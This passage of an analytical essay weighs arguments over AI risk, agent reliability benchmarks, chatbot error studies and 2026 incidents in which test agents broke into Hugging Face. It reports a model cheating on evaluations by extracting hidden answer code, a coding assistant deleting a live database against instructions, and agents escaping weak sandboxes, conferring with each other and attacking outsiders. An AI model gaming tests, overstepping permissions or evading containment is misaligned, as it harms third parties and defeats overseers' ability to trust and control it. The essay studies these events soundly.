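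Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much different risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried considerably more about the present harms than about catastrophe.

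This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about anything else. The experiments were large, and the researchers assigned the headlines at random, so differences between the people who read them are unlikely to explain the result. However, reading a few headlines in a survey is much less exposure than months of news coverage. Coxon's resignation post alone drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

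The experiments also measured worry, and a person can worry about two things at once, whereas Senate committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can push documented harms out of view. Settling that question would require looking at what committees and funders did before and after the warnings became prominent, rather than surveying the public.

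Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that such warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper came out ten months before Coxon resigned. After the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. It is too early to say whether the public's interest will last.

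How much the two concerns compete depends on the measures their proponents want. Turner wants independent auditors to have real access to the most advanced systems, and he wants companies to report possible losses of control. Those auditors could also look for bias and false claims. He also wants governments to license the largest training runs, which would not help an applicant whom a small welfare algorithm wrongly flags.

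## The case that the warnings are exaggerated

Turner's licences would slow the largest AI projects, which many people in the industry think would be a mistake. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that AI gets safer as companies develop it. Yann LeCun thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, accept that AI is unreliable but expect slow adoption and ordinary policymaking to contain the harm. All four restated their views after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

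### Huang and the history of cars

In September 2026 Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He called Altman and Amodei "irresponsible" for their "doomsday narratives", as Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. At a G20 event that month, Huang asked governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

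The comparison with cars offers a good argument for releasing products before they are faultless. Nobody in 1900 could have written the safety rules for a modern car, because engineers learned what to fix from decades of crashes. Chatbots have sometimes improved in the same way. For example, companies promptly fixed almost all of the data leaks on Willison's list. Keeping a product in the laboratory until nobody can find fault with it would keep companies from learning this way. It would also hurt people the product could have helped in the meantime, and that harm is easy to overlook because newspapers don't report it.

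Cars became safer through engineering, but also because governments required seat belts and crash tests and courts made manufacturers pay for defects. Huang wants governments to apply existing laws to AI instead of writing new ones, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a “0% chance”*. Raji and colleagues also hoped to use existing law, but product-liability law had done little about defective software when they wrote. Learning from accidents also works only if people can recover from them, so the comparison with cars can't refute the warnings of extinction, because it assumes they are wrong.

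Huang's 0% is as much a personal opinion as Turner's one in three. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, includes a 2024 essay arguing that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, and that objection applies to zero as well. Huang's figure also covers only the years to 2030, so it addresses what Coxon wrote about the end of this decade but not Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years.

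Huang suspects that companies asking for a slowdown want protection from lawsuits. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to *'Scaring people is unnecessary'* in the Financial Express. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for stronger testing, independent evaluations, coordination between companies and international cooperation, according to the same article. Only the coordination between companies seems likely to need relief from existing law, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Huang has an interest too, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use Nvidia's chips and a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales.

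He doesn't dismiss safety work. In late September Nvidia launched software that confines agents to isolated environments, with a separate monitor that stops any agent trying to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the product "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. Raji and colleagues want someone independent to test sellers' claims of this kind.

That same month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that every company will.

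### LeCun: too limited to take over

LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, said in a lecture in Paris on 16 September that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He wants to replace them with an architecture called JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings to anticipate what will happen in the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear.

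LeCun and Marcus both think that language models lack a proper world model. Marcus concludes that it is dangerous to give such systems power, while LeCun concludes that they are too weak to take it. Both can be right, because a program that could never overpower humanity could still delete a hospital's records. LeCun's argument is therefore a reply to Russell and Christiano, and mostly does not address the warnings about unreliable products, hijacked agents and untested claims.

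LeCun's argument has a gap even as a reply to Christiano. LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. But breaking into a computer is a software task, and Christiano's forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, which consists largely of software and mathematics. A system may not need to understand falling cups to be good at software or mathematics. LeCun could reply that research also takes judgement and new ideas.

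LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents did what people had asked, that their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right about the sandboxes. But Russell uses the story of King Midas to illustrate how a machine can do what people asked in a way that nobody wanted, and he blames the way developers specify goals. Better sandboxes would help whichever of them is right about the cause.

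LeCun worries less about extinction than about large companies shaping the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. AMI Labs, one of those competitors, is trying to build the kind of system that he says language models can't become, so the limits of language models offer no reassurance about his own work if it succeeds. For that reassurance, he relies on gradual progress and safety standards. He said in Seoul that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Raji and the 25 scientists in *Science* also held up aviation's rules as a model.

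### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not an insult.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast treats inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them as separate steps, each with its own speed limits. If a new model reads X-rays very well, a company still has to turn it into a product that works with hospital records, hospitals have to reorganise who checks what, and regulators have to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects of AI to take decades, even if models improve quickly, which would give institutions time to adapt.

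Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with much of what the critics say about today's products. Their newsletter used to be called *AI Snake Oil*, after their book about dubious AI products, and in February 2026 they and Stephan Rabanser published a paper on the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. Unreliability even supports their forecast that AI will take time to spread, because careful organisations are slow to adopt a tool they can't trust.

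Criminals, however, don't have to wait for organisations, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. One example they give is programs that search software for security flaws far faster than people can. Anyone has been able to download these for years, but defenders have better access to their own systems and use the programs to find and fix flaws. Against biological weapons, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

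They prefer resilience to restricting AI models because they think restrictions wouldn't stop the models from spreading. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They also worry about government overreach, as when the US government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. But resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They admit that the federal government is not good at this, and nobody is carrying out the plan, which makes it hard to rely on.

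*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, concedes that the earlier position paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. This is a large concession because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted anything, so slow adoption could not have contained it.

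They still think that known methods of "AI control", which limit a model from the outside rather than changing it through training, would have prevented it. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they want companies to invest more in it and to be liable for what their agents do. They also see support for their prediction that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually, because the agents were caught while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is weak evidence, since an agent that hid its traces well might not have been noticed.

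### Driverless taxis

Crash data from driverless taxis provide a test of Huang's comparison with cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the reductions by type of crash, regardless of fault.

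| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | Not reported |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | Not reported |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 390 |

Waymo estimated the human rate itself. It starts from police reports in the areas where its taxis operate, adjusts for location and type of road, and leaves out motorways, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Because people don't report every minor crash to the police, Waymo then applies a 32% correction to injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be between about 2.6 and 2.9, depending on how Waymo applied it, and Waymo's rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower.

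The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. If 55 avoided crashes amount to a 95% reduction, Waymo expected about 58 and had about 3. Even with three times as many crashes, the reduction would be about 84%. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, did its own study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

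Neither result shows how the taxis would do everywhere. It almost never snows where they operate, and Waymo's comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. The taxis also often drive empty between fares, which probably lowers the injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis can reasonably compare them with the average driver, but a fairer test of whether software drives better than people would compare Waymo with people in equally modern cars.

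Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such totals can work as public relations and play down odd cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. When Waymo's taxis blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut, the blockages counted in the table only if somebody was hurt. The incident also shows that one fault in shared software can stop many cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, accepts that the taxis are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

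Waymo's safety record is very good evidence that an AI system can do a dangerous job more safely than people, and it allows an estimate of the harm that delay could cause. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter. By the company's own figures, human drivers would have about 155 more injury crashes over that distance. But Waymo had to report every crash to a federal regulator while it built this record, and outsiders could check its results against police data. Chatbot makers mostly face no comparable reporting rules or outside checks.

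### Why chatbots have no crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, and judging it requires the rate for people doing the same job. There are no good equivalents of these figures for chatbots.

Chatbot conversations are harder to compare than miles driven on similar streets, because a user might ask for a poem and then for the dose of a drug. Developers can count conversations, but outsiders can't see how many were about medicine. Harm is even harder to count, because police often attend a crash, whereas someone who takes the wrong dose may never mention where the advice came from. Suppose researchers learned of 1,000 such cases in a year. The rate of harm would be one in 1,000 if there were a million conversations about doses. With a billion conversations, it would be one in a million, which might be better than the advice people get from friends,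 though nobody knows the rate for friends either.

Tests such as the one by Magesh and colleagues use a known number of questions, but researchers choose the questions, and users may ask easier or stranger ones. Developers also replace their models so often that a good record may belong to a product nobody uses any more.

Agents are even harder to compare, because one task may take five steps and another 5,000, and a failure may mean booking the wrong flight or breaking into another company. Counting failures would not settle the argument about extinction either. If 271 million miles are too few to measure road deaths, a few years without a takeover can't establish that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million.

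### The White House accord

President Trump has sided with the builders. In September he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". According to Hong, he also phoned Huang during a presentation and said much the same. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

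That day Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though he called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

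An external auditor could be useful, especially one that publishes what it finds. But Amodei wants to slow down the most advanced AI and Huang doesn't, yet both of their companies signed, which suggests that the accord doesn't commit either of them to much.

### Where the replies conflict

LeCun isn't worried, because he thinks language models will stay limited. Huang expects AI to keep advancing and wants it to advance quickly. If AI advances at the pace Huang expects, LeCun's main reason for calm gets weaker. Companies that buy Nvidia's chips in the hope of turning language models into human-level AI are wasting their money if LeCun is right. But the models could still be useful for other things, so the two men's views don't entirely conflict.

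Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also weakens the builders' argument about delay. If hospitals and offices take many years to adopt a new model, releasing it six months later may do their patients and customers little harm. The harm from delay is clearest for a product like Waymo's, which people can use as soon as it arrives in their city.

Huang thinks existing laws are enough, while Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for their agents. LeCun calls the break-ins totally preventable. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that better containment would have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, but they expect prevention to get harder as agents improve. Nvidia says its new software could have stopped the agents. These arguments are reassuring only if companies take such precautions, and OpenAI had not taken them in July.

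## Whether AI systems are becoming reliable

Huang's comparison with cars assumes that AI gets more dependable as it gets more capable. Marcus has argued for decades that it won't, at least with current methods. Since early 2025, the length of tasks that the best models complete four times out of five has grown from minutes to hours, so by that measure reliability is rising. But these tasks are several times shorter than the headline figures suggest, and researchers at Princeton have found only small gains in how consistently agents behave.

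### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.9% per step, the probability of completing all 100 steps is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. The two agents are hard to tell apart on a single step, yet one usually fails at the whole task and the other usually succeeds. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore suddenly make a useless product useful.

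Agents can correct some of their mistakes. If an agent that gets 99% of its steps right notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. A programming agent can often find its errors by running its code and reading the error messages, but an agent that has misunderstood a customer's complaint gets no error message.

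Failures also cluster in particular tasks. An agent could get 99% of steps right overall by failing every step of one task in 100 and none in the rest. It would then complete 99% of its tasks, instead of the 37% expected if errors occurred independently across 100-step tasks. Such an agent would also be easier to use, because a user could learn which tasks not to give it.

### METR's time horizons

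METR gives AI agents 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results are scored. METR runs a model about six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time a human expert needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

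METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, because it is the easiest to estimate. Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, so the 80% horizon is closer to what a user needs. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, found a simple way to get from one to the other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, as the radioactivity of a sample does, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The two horizons have a fixed ratio:

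$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

This worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a predicted 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

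In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks that included more long ones. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates mostly lay within the old margins of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The third column of the table shows the result of applying Ord's ratio to these values.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured (95% interval) |
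|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

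All six models fall short of the prediction, but the intervals are wide and four of them include it. The shortfalls aren't independent evidence, because all the models did the same tasks. METR claims only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate, because just five of METR's tasks take people that long.

Still, the 80% horizon has grown quickly. It was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 25 minutes for GPT-5 that August, according to a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. The change of tasks accounts for some of the difference, but it less than doubled Opus 4.5's result.

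The gap between the length of task a model can complete half the time (its 50% horizon) and 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) doesn't seem to be closing. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about 5.6 times its 80% horizon, or roughly two and a half doublings. METR currently estimates that horizons double every 129 days. If that continues, models released about ten and a half months after Mythos Preview will succeed 80% of the time on tasks as long as those it completes half the time.

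### Why the failures cluster

Ord no longer holds that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task. In 2026 he wrote that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026). But Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't establish this decline.

An AI agent can appear to become more reliable as it works because it fails most of the hard tasks early. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. Over all tasks, it gets through the first hour 55% of the time and both hours 42.5% of the time, so 77% of the attempts that get through the first hour also get through the second.

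Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

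Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who looked at how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of completing it four times in a row. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, four successes in a row would be as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the maximum length would be four times shorter than for a single success. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. An agent that has completed a task once is therefore more likely to complete it again than its average success rate suggests. This should reassure a company that needs the same job done every night, provided the job stays the same.

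Zhao's own results go further but are less certain. For the five leading models on METR's original tasks, they suggest that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later view. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also acknowledges that the explanation may instead be that the time people need is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for a machine.

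This disagreement matters most for jobs where an 80% success rate isn't good enough. Under Ord's constant failure rate, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon would be about 15 minutes. The kind of curve that METR fits, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about three and a half minutes. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

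### Cheating and judgement

A model's success rate is misleading if it includes tasks the model passed by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

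Other models have this problem too. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Without such checks, a user may mistake a cheating agent for a reliable one.

METR's tasks also favour machines because a program has to be able to score them, and developers can train models heavily on tasks of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The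 models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Success rates on a company's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own product, but they are not flattering, which makes them more believable.

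They also fit the evidence that failures cluster. If every task had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task would turn a success rate of 46% into $0.46^2 \approx 21\%$, but the agents achieved 35%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training but only 25% of jobs writing the software that runs finished models, so a single average for "research tasks" would mislead a researcher doing either kind of work.

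Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such data discredit using METR's chart to describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Forecasts that extend METR's results to the newest models are 33 and 41 times higher.

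Part of this gap may come from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take METR's contractors more than two and a half hours, which is close to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. Even a tenfold adjustment, which is an upper estimate, would leave the numbers below the forecasts for newer models. Still, Naam has good reason to warn people not to read a three-hour horizon as three hours of their own work.

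### The Princeton study of reliability

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not whether it fails on the same tasks each time, whether it recognises its failures, or how much damage they do. It counts a deleted database the same as a badly formatted answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure these properties separately. They point out that Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database even though its instructions forbade it.

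The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not the models released that autumn. Each model attempted every task five times. The study used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web searches and files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. It excluded the other 24 tasks in the original τ-bench set because they contained errors.

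The researchers used 12 measures, which they grouped into four properties:

| Property | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task and compared the outcomes, the actions taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made one in five tool calls fail |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was and compared the answer with the result |
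| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate how serious they were |

They averaged the first three into an overall score and reported safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster. The overall score improved only slightly over 24 months, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

The agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many had more trouble with reworded requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

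Newer models were also better calibrated, but that doesn't necessarily help a user decide which answers to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't identify the 20% it got wrong. The models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

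The weak result on consistency needs careful reading because of the way the researchers scored outcomes. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five attempts at a task or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. A model that goes from never completing a task to usually completing it therefore gets a lower score, although most users would call that an improvement. The researchers designed the measure to be independent of accuracy. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

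This helps to reconcile the study with METR's finding that models are completing longer tasks at a given success rate. Rabanser and colleagues found that models often fail to repeat their success on tasks they can do. Customers benefit from the longer tasks, but they have to keep checking the work until consistency catches up. Higher success rates would eventually bring consistency, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but the models in the study were far from that point.

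The study covers only two tests, with one software set-up for each, and the model used to rate safety can make mistakes. Its results also support a view that two of its co-authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, hold publicly: they expect unreliability to slow the spread of AI. But the measures are explicit, and other researchers can repeat the tests on newer models.

Rabanser and colleagues sensibly conclude that an agent needs to be more reliable when people supervise it less. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews its work, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds on its own.

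### News

Most people use chatbots to ask questions, and they may not know enough to spot a wrong answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025. They assessed whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated fact from opinion and gave enough context.

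The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The headline of the press release, reproduced in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, presented this as assistants misrepresenting the news 45% of the time. That is somewhat misleading, because the most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. A missing or wrong link is a fault, but the answer may still be true. Major problems with accuracy, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers.

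Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a similar number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The study didn't test people on the same questions, so it can't show whether someone would learn more from an assistant than from a friend or a quick search.

The BBC published a smaller study in February 2025, and the results improved somewhat between the two rounds. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be valuable because companies have replaced the models behind all four assistants since the test. The 45% figure describes products from mid-2025 and doesn't measure how often an assistant is wrong in December 2026.

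### Medical decisions

A model can give good answers in a test and still fail to help the person using it. Bean and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios written by doctors, say what might be wrong, and choose a response ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

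When the researchers gave them the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without an assigned chatbot.

Most of the knowledge was lost in the conversation. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when the model offered several. In one case, two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

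Random assignment makes the study strong evidence about the models and users it tested. But the models date from 2024, and a newer one might do better by asking for the missing details. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or less clearly. Still, the study shows a general weakness in tests that give a model a complete, well-written question. A company that advertises a score from such a test has measured only one part of the system its customers will use.

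### Court filings

Lawyers who use chatbots have produced the best-documented errors, because the cases that chatbots invent end up in public records. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had made up. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public list of 2,203 matters, more than half of which dated from 2026.

These cases prove that the errors reach courts and that people keep making them despite years of publicity. They don't show that chatbots are getting worse, because the number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

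$$\text{cases} = \text{filings} \times \text{share using AI} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share caught and recorded}$$

Here the error rate is the share of AI-assisted filings that contain something invented. Suppose that in one year the share of filings that use AI triples, judges and opposing lawyers catch twice as large a share of the errors, and the error rate halves. The number of recorded cases then triples ($3 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 3$), even though AI-assisted filings have become twice as reliable. The number could also fall while the error rate rises, if judges get tired of writing about the problem.

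The error rate in court filings depends on lawyers as well as the chatbot, because a court sees only the mistakes in citations that nobody checked properly before filing. Counts of invented cases also miss subtler errors, such as the misdescriptions of real cases that Magesh and colleagues found when they tested legal research tools.

A court could measure the error rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and asking the lawyers which filings they had prepared with AI. If it did this every year, it could also tell whether the rate was falling.

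## What the agent break-ins of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in their work, including the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government agency. These break-ins affected outsiders, whereas a court case invented by a chatbot mostly harms the lawyer who used it and the lawyer's client. People who warn of a loss of control treat the break-ins as some of their best evidence. The incidents show that agents can attack real outsiders without anyone telling them to, and that developers can take weeks to notice. They are much weaker evidence about the risk from products on sale, because in every well-documented case the agents were running in tests or internal work with weakened safeguards.

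### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of secret text. According to its technical report, OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

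OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, without internet access or contact with the others. Some agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Of the tasks agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

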